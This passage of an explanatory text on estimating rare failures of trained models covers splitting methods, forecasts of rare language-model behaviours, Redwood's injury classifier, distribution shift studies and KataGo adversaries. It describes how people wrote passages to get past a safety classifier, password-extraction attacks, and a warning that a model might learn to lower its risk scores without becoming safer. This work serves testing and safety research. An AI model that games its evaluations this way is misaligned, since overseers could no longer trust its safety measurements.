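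P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The program estimates one factor at a time:

1. It draws, say, 1,000 random inputs and scores them.
2. It sets the first level at the score that the top 10% reach, so the first factor is 0.1.
3. It discards the other 90% and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. It makes many small random changes to each copy and rejects any change that takes the score below the level. This turns the copies into a varied sample of the inputs above that level.
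5. It sets a new level from the new scores and repeats the process until the level reaches zero.

Suppose the program passes five levels in this way and then finds that 30% of the last 1,000 inputs fail. The estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million. With 100 small changes per copy, the process takes about half a million runs of the model. Plain sampling would need about seven million runs for the same precision, assuming the changed copies are as good as independent draws.

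Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 properties. Plain sampling, with ten billion inputs per property, missed 8 of these violations. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and typically took three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

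A result of zero is weaker evidence than a detected violation. The program stops and returns zero when its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about one in 10¹⁰⁹) in one experiment on digits. It can also miss failures in small regions that the score doesn't help it find. Webb and colleagues point out that missed failures matter most when an attacker is looking for them.

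Researchers have recently adapted these ideas to language models. With plain sampling, estimating a probability of about one in 100,000 may take around a million replies, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Its method leaves the model unaltered and devotes more of the sampling to half-finished replies that look informative. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts multilevel splitting itself. A tester who mainly wants to find failures may not need exact probabilities, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which prompts to sample further after only a few replies to each.

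### Extrapolating from the worst scores

The methods so far estimate failure rates under conditions a tester can sample. A developer may also want to know how bad the worst query will be among far more queries than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this from the highest-risk queries in a small test set.

They give each query an elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this into a score

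ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggest that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that one query in n should exceed, by setting S to 1/n:

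ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and dividing once more gives about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

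The forecast depends on strong assumptions. The test queries and later queries must come from the same distribution, the line must stay straight far beyond the test data, and the test set must include the kinds of query that will prove worst.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and compared the forecasts with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of judging whole replies.

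The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that is not safe enough.

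In a smaller test, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would have an elicitation probability above one half. None of the experiments covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries, but a real service may answer billions.

Besides the risk from the worst query, small risks from many queries can add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and with 1,000 test queries their forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average.

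### Why the forecasts can be too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found less encouraging results on real conversations. They took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

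They divide the error into three parts. The first is random noise in the highest test scores, which tends to make a forecast based on ten scores too high. This may explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. The second is any bend in the line, which can push the forecast either way. The third arises when the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of prompt, and it always makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100 million causes a serious failure, a test set of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion uses will include about 100. No forecasting method can correct for this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

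Forecasts also become less accurate when people change how they use the model. Schwarzer and Niekum ran an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret. They tested it only on the mildest kind of attempt to extract the password, then exposed it to stronger kinds, and the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also prove that, with enough queries, two distributions can be extremely close by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and still differ enormously in their worst cases, so a small measured shift is no reason to trust the forecast.

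To fix this, they train the model so that its highest scores follow the line. On the WildChat prompts, this cut the squared forecast error to about a third while barely changing the model. The result is promising, but they tested the method on a small model, and they warn that a model might learn to lower its scores without becoming safer.

### When people look for the failures

All these estimates assume that inputs arrive by chance. An experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how poorly they can predict the failure rate when people look for failures. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue short story excerpts by one sentence, and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. They then hired people to write passages describing injuries that the classifier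 would miss, and trained it on those passages.

"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" measured the ordinary failure rate on 100,033 story snippets that were not selected for injuries. People labelled each snippet at least twice and found injuries in 2,447 of them.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the ordinary snippets | 2 | 2 |
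| Average time to find a failure, with search tools | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without tools | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The classifier also blocked about a quarter of the harmless snippets, so before adversarial training it let through roughly 73,000, including the two that described injuries. This is a failure rate of about 0.003%, so a tester would have to label more than 30,000 accepted snippets, on average, to find one failure. A person using the search tools, which highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, needed 13 minutes to find one.

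The ordinary test could not show whether adversarial training had reduced the failure rate. It found only two failures each time, so the true rate could be three times the measured one, and the test would probably not detect even a halving. Ziegler and colleagues suggested using multilevel splitting to measure such low rates more precisely.

The search times showed a clear improvement, but they can't be converted into a failure rate because they depend on the searchers' skill, their tools and what they count as a success. The searchers could also edit the continuation, while a user of the finished system would control only the opening of the story, so a user might take longer to get a harmful sentence past the classifier.

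Still, a few determined users can cause more failures than all the ordinary ones. Suppose one input in 10,000 comes from somebody who has found a way past the classifier. In the weighted sum, these inputs form a cell with a weight of 0.0001 and an error rate of 100%. They add 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, more than three times the 0.003% from ordinary use. Their weight is also hard to predict, because people may share a successful method or drop one that stops working.

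Ziegler, writing later as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, said that the tone of Redwood's original blog post had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate, and serious failures remained. Using the tools, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it only a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

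dmz also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the hired writers' examples. Most of those examples were borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had been hurt the day before. If he is right, the doubling in search time applies mainly to people who search in the same way, and someone with a different method might find failures as quickly as before.

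## Do failures on constructed inputs predict failures on natural ones?

Weighting each cell's error rate by how often its inputs occur works only if the rate holds for the inputs people actually submit. Constructed tests often use substitutes for real inputs. To test a classifier on fog, for example, testers usually add computer-generated fog to clear photographs, because photographs of real fog are scarce and need labelling. The classifier's error rate may be higher or lower in real fog, which also affects what people photograph and from how far away.

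Researchers have mostly studied this question with image classifiers. They test many models on constructed and natural inputs and check whether the same models do well on both. A distribution shift is synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, and natural if it comes from unmodified images.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic shifts included 38 corruptions and several PGD attacks. The natural shifts included video frames, photographs of objects in varied scenes, and ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection process.

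Models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs usually do better on shifted ones too, so a high score on shifted photographs may only reflect general accuracy. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted ones, and β(acc₁) is the typical acc₂ for models with the same acc₁. β is estimated from 78 models with no special training for robustness.

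Suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on shifted ones, and model B scores 90% and 76%. If the trend predicts shifted accuracies of 69% for A and 81% for B, A has an effective robustness of +6 points and B of −5, although B is slightly more accurate on the shifted photographs. Real values on ImageNetV2 are smaller. For example, the model EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent lost 7.5 points where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

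Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models, so robustness to corruptions poorly predicted how a model would handle new photographs once its ordinary accuracy was taken into account. One reason may be that hardly any model had more than two percentage points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which left little variation to predict. But they reached similar conclusions with the other natural shifts.

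The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. More data did not always help: a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, and found that this did not change effective robustness. Diversity may matter more than quantity, but training on random fractions of one dataset doesn't test that directly.

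They also tested ImageNet-A, the photographs selected because a ResNet-50 classifier got them wrong. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A collection of one model's failures can therefore look extremely hard and still be a poor guide to how a better model will do.

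### Resemblance between training and test

Another 2020 paper, *The Many Faces of Robustness* by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, had more encouraging results. It introduced DeepAugment, which trains models on synthetically altered images, and found that it helped with the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues confirmed this, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R when DeepAugment was combined with AugMix, a method that mixes several simple alterations. So robustness to synthetic changes carries over to some natural shifts.

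Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suggest that the two papers disagree because they used different shifts. They think robustness carries over between changes that a network represents similarly, but usually not between changes that it represents differently. They tested this on pairs of synthetic changes, but not on natural images.

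To measure resemblance, they record how a change alters a network's internal features, averaged over many images. They then measure the distance from a corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations, the alterations used in training. They use the closest because a network needs few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or dark, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

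Mintun and colleagues trained models with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance between the augmentations and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate. An augmentation can resemble a corruption even if developers obey ImageNet-C's rule against training on its corruptions. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a photograph produces something close to motion blur.

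They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C, and chose severities that made it about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives error rates.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
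| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, beat ordinary training by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. AugMix and Patch Gaussian were almost level on ImageNet-C but four points apart on the new benchmark. The broadest method's advantage shrank by less than half. Five models whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the new benchmark isn't simply harder.

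Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruption types like training examples and holding out some dissimilar types for the final test. Fifteen types are a very small sample of the ways an image can degrade, however many photographs there are of each type.

### Selecting corruptions that predict better

The choice of corruptions also affects how well a benchmark predicts natural shifts. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much each pair of 40 candidate corruptions overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one makes a model more robust to the other. A benchmark with three kinds of noise and one colour change, for instance, mostly measures robustness to noise.

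The researchers sorted the candidate corruptions into six groups with similar patterns of overlap, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. They then made 1,000 selections, each with three corruptions drawn at random from every group, and tested 21 models on them. For each selection, they calculated the correlation between the models' accuracy losses on the corruptions and their losses on five natural collections.

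The average correlation was 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P, the two existing benchmarks. Variety mattered more than the number of corruptions. Sets of six corruptions averaged 0.668 when all six came from two groups and 0.716 when each came from a different group, which is slightly higher than either existing benchmark.

The improvement varied by dataset. On ImageNet-R, the new selections had a correlation of 0.707, while neither existing benchmark exceeded 0.565. On ImageNetV2, the new selections had a correlation of 0.785, lower than the existing benchmarks' 0.857 and 0.920. Laugros and colleagues could not explain this.

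Laugros and colleagues found much higher correlations than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, even for the existing benchmarks on ImageNetV2, so better corruptions can't explain the difference. More likely, the correlations are higher because Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy without subtracting a trend. More accurate models tend to lose less under both kinds of shift, which raises the correlation. The two papers also used different models. A tester who only wants to know which model will lose the least accuracy can use the higher figures, but they don't show that the corruptions reveal much beyond ordinary accuracy.

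### The trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots accuracy on the training distribution against accuracy on a shifted one for more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. With the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ applied to both accuracies, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2, 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years, and 99.0% on CIFAR-10 images with synthetic fog. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

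Their simple theory assumes two equally common classes whose inputs scatter around the points μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of an input's coordinates, using weights θ scaled to length 1, and chooses a class by the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ).

Now suppose that a shift multiplies μ by α, adds a movement of size b in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. The new accuracy is

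acc₂ = Φ((α θ·μ + b θ·Δ) / (γσ)).

With n input values, a random direction Δ is nearly at right angles to θ, so θ·Δ is typically only about 1/√n. If n is large, that term almost disappears, which leaves

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁).

This is a straight line with the same slope for every linear classifier. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 95% ordinary accuracy gets 87.5% after the shift, and one with 99% gets 94.8%.

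The argument requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model. If an attacker sets Δ opposite to θ, then θ·Δ is −1, which gives the attacker the same √n advantage that the gradient sign step has over random noise. Models with the same ordinary accuracy can then lose very different amounts of accuracy. A model's accuracy under attack therefore need not predict its accuracy under natural shifts, which are not chosen to exploit that model.

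### Where the trend fails

Some natural shifts produce no such line. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, models learn to find tumours in slides from several hospitals and are then tested on slides from a new one, where the staining and imaging differ. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one.

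Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 also broke the pattern, and the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. The theory suggests that this is because real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, while the noise is equally strong in all of them, so it does most damage to models that rely on the directions in which images hardly vary. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, the figure rose to 93%. Noise of equal strength in every direction is therefore one of the less representative tests, although it is the easiest kind to program.

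The trend can even reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can cause this when the inputs also contain many irrelevant features. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports reversals outside controlled settings.

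A reversal may also be hidden inside a collection that follows the line on average. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets where the trend breaks down, and found large ones whose members had something recognisable in common. MIT EECS's article on this research, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

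A higher average accuracy can hide lower accuracy on a subgroup. In an invented example, model A is more accurate than model B at one hospital, and both are then tested on 1,000 patients at a second. Model A is right for 95% of 600 patients and 70% of the other 400, or 85% overall. Model B is right for 85% and 80% of the same groups, or 83% overall. Model A is therefore more accurate overall but ten percentage points less accurate for the group of 400.

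A search for reversed subsets will tend to find some by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when a subset is large and its members share a recognisable property. A tester can check whether the reversal recurs by measuring new models on the same subset.

### How far apart to space severities

Even within one kind of synthetic change, a model that succeeds at one severity may fail at the next. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained digit classifiers on clean and slightly noisy images, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve generalisation. They then tested them at noise levels from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.08, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

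The table shows accuracy at three neighbouring levels. Each figure is the average for the three of the 20 models that did best at 0.32.

| Network and training method | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, Spectral Decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

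CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at the first level, but five points behind one step later and more than ten behind after two steps. The two kinds of ResNet-50 were almost equal at 0.32 and 22 points apart at 0.48. Picking the best models at 0.32 favours those that were lucky there, which may slightly exaggerate the falls. But Li, Hong and colleagues saw similar patterns in photographs altered to look as if taken in dim light.

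A tester should therefore place test points closest together where the error rate crosses the bound. With a 5% bound, the ordinary ResNet-50 passes at 0.32, with 2.6% errors, and fails at 0.40, with 16%. Testing at 0.36, halfway between them, shows which half contains the limit, and two more tests, each halving the remaining range, locate it to within 0.01. Evenly spaced points would need seven tests for the same precision.

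Halving assumes that errors increase with severity, which is not always true. Li, Hong and colleagues found that training on strongly shifted images sometimes made a model robust to all milder shifts, but sometimes lowered its accuracy on them. A model that passes a severe test therefore still needs some mild ones. It also needs tests beyond the severity expected in use, because a model close to a sudden drop in accuracy may look as safe as one far from it.

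### Predicting accuracy on unlabelled data

The gap between synthetic and natural shifts also affects methods that predict accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it used rank correlation to measure how well a method ranked the models by true accuracy. A correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking, and the paper calls a method effective if its correlation exceeds 0.7.

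*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when accuracy follows a straight line, the rate at which two models give the same answer often follows nearly the same line. Agreement, one of the best methods, uses this finding. A tester can measure agreement on unlabelled images and use the agreement line to estimate the accuracy line.

| Dataset | Shift | Effective methods, of ten | Correlation for Agreement |
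|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | 9 | 0.991 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 | 0.932 |
| ImageNetV2 | Repeated data collection | 5 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruptions at the highest severity | 4 | 0.933 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0 | 0.508 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0 | 0.162 |
| CheXpert | Women who are ill | 1 | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | A new hospital | 2 | −0.637 |

ODP-Bench concludes that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts, though its results are more mixed. Nine methods worked on the natural backgrounds of NICO++, and only four worked on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, most of them natural. As expected, it failed on Camelyon17, where out-of-distribution accuracy isn't linearly related to in-distribution accuracy.

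The clearest failures came from shortcuts, which mislead confidence-based methods. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so models learn to use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour and then confidently misjudge blond men. The methods worked fairly well on single categories of another dataset that had no strong shortcut, so the small size of the group was not in itself the problem. A developer who validated a prediction method only on CIFAR-10-C would have seen almost perfect results and missed this weakness.

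### Large pretrained models

Results from models trained on huge collections of captioned images further weaken the link between synthetic and natural robustness. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) called a model robust if it reached at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of its accuracy under a shift. Three models met this standard for natural shifts, and all three had learned from images paired with text. Two of them had no published results for artificial shifts such as noise and blur. The third, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, kept 94% of its accuracy under natural shifts but only 68% under artificial ones. A ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks showed the opposite pattern, keeping 39% under natural shifts and 65% under artificial ones.

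These models had probably seen many drawings and unusual photographs during training, so some of the natural shifts may have been in-distribution for them. Li, Hong and colleagues found that CLIP models adapted to new tasks could be extremely sensitive to even a mild shift if it was rare in their original training data. Both results fit the explanation by Mintun and colleagues that robustness depends on resemblance to the training data. Testers can't easily check that resemblance when a model's developers keep the training data secret.

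*OODBench* (2026) addresses the question less directly. It compared how much performance nine large vision-language models lost on difficult samples and on out-of-distribution samples. Losses on difficult samples varied much more between models, and the models that lost most on one kind did not necessarily lose most on the other. With only nine models, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from chance, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate link. The result is still a reason not to substitute hard questions for a test of distribution shift.

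*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) looks for signs inside a model that it will generalise poorly. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy only weakly predicted how useful the internal features were for classes the classifiers had never seen. Some measures of how the features are arranged predicted this better. However, all the classifiers scored between 88% and 95% on ordinary images, and such a narrow range makes accuracy look less informative than it would across a wider one.

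Evidence for text is scarcer. Taori and colleagues cite a study by Belinkov and Bisk in which robustness to synthetic changes to single words only partly carried over to natural changes. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) question whether even natural out-of-distribution datasets reveal the failures that matter in use. They compare results on these datasets with known weaknesses of question-answering models.

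### Which constructed tests carry over

Constructed tests carry over best when they closely imitate the natural change. Laugros and colleagues cite research in which robustness to synthetic blur strongly predicted robustness to real blur. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to attacks helped with neighbouring video frames, which differ in ways that resemble small pixel changes. They scored each model on whichever nearby frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness (accuracy beyond what their standard test accuracy predicts) of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. However, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate on these frames than ordinary ones, by 8.5 and 0.7 points respectively, because adversarial training had lowered their overall accuracy.

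A test is less informative if the developers trained the model on similar changes. Models trained with Patch Gaussian scored well on ImageNet-C mostly because they had trained on noise. A tester should therefore find out which augmentations the developers used and include corruptions that look different from all of them.

Corruptions also can't expose a shortcut unless they break the correlation it relies on. Adding fog to the CelebA photographs would not reveal the errors on blond men, because the link between sex and hair colour would stay the same. The tester needs photographs of blond men, or a generator that can change hair colour without altering the rest of the face.

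Failures found by adversarial search are the least reliable predictors of natural failures, because the search looks for input changes that harm one particular model. Adversarial search is still the right test when some users are attackers.

Even if error rates on constructed and natural inputs were perfectly correlated across models, the two rates could still differ. Almost every model on the ImageNetV2 line is less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. Before using the constructed rate in a map, a tester should compare it with the rate on a small labelled sample of natural inputs. Suppose a model errs on 4% of photographs with synthetic fog, but gets 30 of 300 photographs of real fog wrong. Its error rate in real fog is then probably between 7% and 14%, so that cell fails a 5% bound. If it had got only 12 wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, so the tester would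 need more photographs to be confident that the cell passes.

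## Why can testing not show that the map is complete?

Comparing constructed tests with natural inputs makes the cells already on a map more trustworthy, but it doesn't reveal failures that the map leaves out. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show a program has bugs but can never show it has none. This limit also matters in practice for trained models, because researchers keep finding serious failures in systems that had passed enormous numbers of tests.

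### A failure on an axis nobody had chosen

One such system is KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022 for playing the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It looks ahead before each move, and its number of "visits" is roughly how many positions it examines. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

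Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary began with random play and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost every game against the full-strength program, so it started against early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one each time it won often enough.

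The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and searched for another adversary in the same way.

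The second adversary found a different weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo reacts too late to stop this. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without look-ahead, 95.7% at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million visits.

The adversary that beats KataGo plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. A map of KataGo's results by opponent strength would therefore place the adversary among the weak amateurs, where KataGo looks safest. The map would not show the failure because it has no axis for the ring of stones that the adversary uses to win. Human experts have since beaten KataGo with the same trick without a computer's help, so the failure is not limited to machine opponents.

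In training, KataGo's opponent was always a copy of itself, which misjudged rings in the same way. Self-play therefore did not expose the weakness, even though either side could have won by exploiting it.

### Adding the missing axis

Once someone has found a failure like this, a tester can add the axis to the map and a developer can train on it. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with rings, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting networks and two other defences by training new adversaries against each.

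One of the other two defences alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Games the adversary won |
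|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Offers of stones, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ninth adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
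| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, and the separately trained adversary in the table almost stopped winning once KataGo looked further ahead. But none of the defended programs was safe. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with changes to its size, its position or the stones inside it, that a person would find no harder to handle than the original. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks had not learned the general idea of a ring, which amateurs learn easily.

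The first adversary in the table led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbade KataGo from recapturing. This attack did not use a ring, so an axis for rings would not have revealed the failure, just as an axis for opponents' strength did not reveal the failures involving rings.

The arms race also produced some false passes. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did fairly poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, so a tester who stopped there might have thought those versions were robust. The ninth adversary beat every version, even when KataGo searched far ahead. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

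Defending KataGo against any fixed attack took little computing power, and in the arms race the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. If developers could find varied attacks using less computing power, they might be able to train against enough of them to protect the model from the rest. No one in these experiments got that far, and a tester who found no new attacks still could not tell whether none were left or the search had missed them.

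### Full coverage with errors remaining

Another approach is to measure how much of the model the tests have used. Software engineers do this for ordinary programs with code coverage, the share of a program's statements that run during testing. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains that running more statements makes a faulty one more likely to run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every input.

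*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons covered. On 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, neuron coverage was only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% for three networks, so a large ordinary test set can leave many neurons uncovered. *DeepXplore* presents neuron coverage as a good measure of how comprehensive testing is.

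A tiny invented network shows how coverage can be complete while errors remain. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and it should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is above 0.5. Its two neurons compute

h₁ = max(x₁ − 0.5, 0) and h₂ = max(x₂ − 0.5, 0),

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above zero. The input (0.9, 0.1) activates the first neuron, and (0.1, 0.9) activates the second. The network gets both right, so two tests give 100% neuron coverage and no errors. But it also answers "yes" to (0.9, 0.9), where the right answer is "no". If all inputs are equally likely, it is wrong on a quarter of them.

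Researchers have proposed finer criteria, several of which appear in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). One divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. In the example, a tester can satisfy this criterion by moving x₁ from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 0.1, and then moving x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 0.1. All these tests pass because the error occurs only when both values are high, and the criterion still measures each neuron separately, so it doesn't require a test of that combination.

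Requiring the tests to activate every pair of neurons together would catch this error, but it would miss errors that occur only when three neurons are active together. The power grid network described earlier has 150 neurons. These form 11,175 pairs, but they have 2¹⁵⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, too many for any test set to cover.

There is also evidence of the problem in real networks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. Low neuron coverage can still reveal gaps in testing, because a neuron that stays inactive in every test may take part in untested behaviour. The share of cells filled on a feature map needs the same caution, as the blank cells on the maps of language models showed.

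### Failures that no efficient search can find

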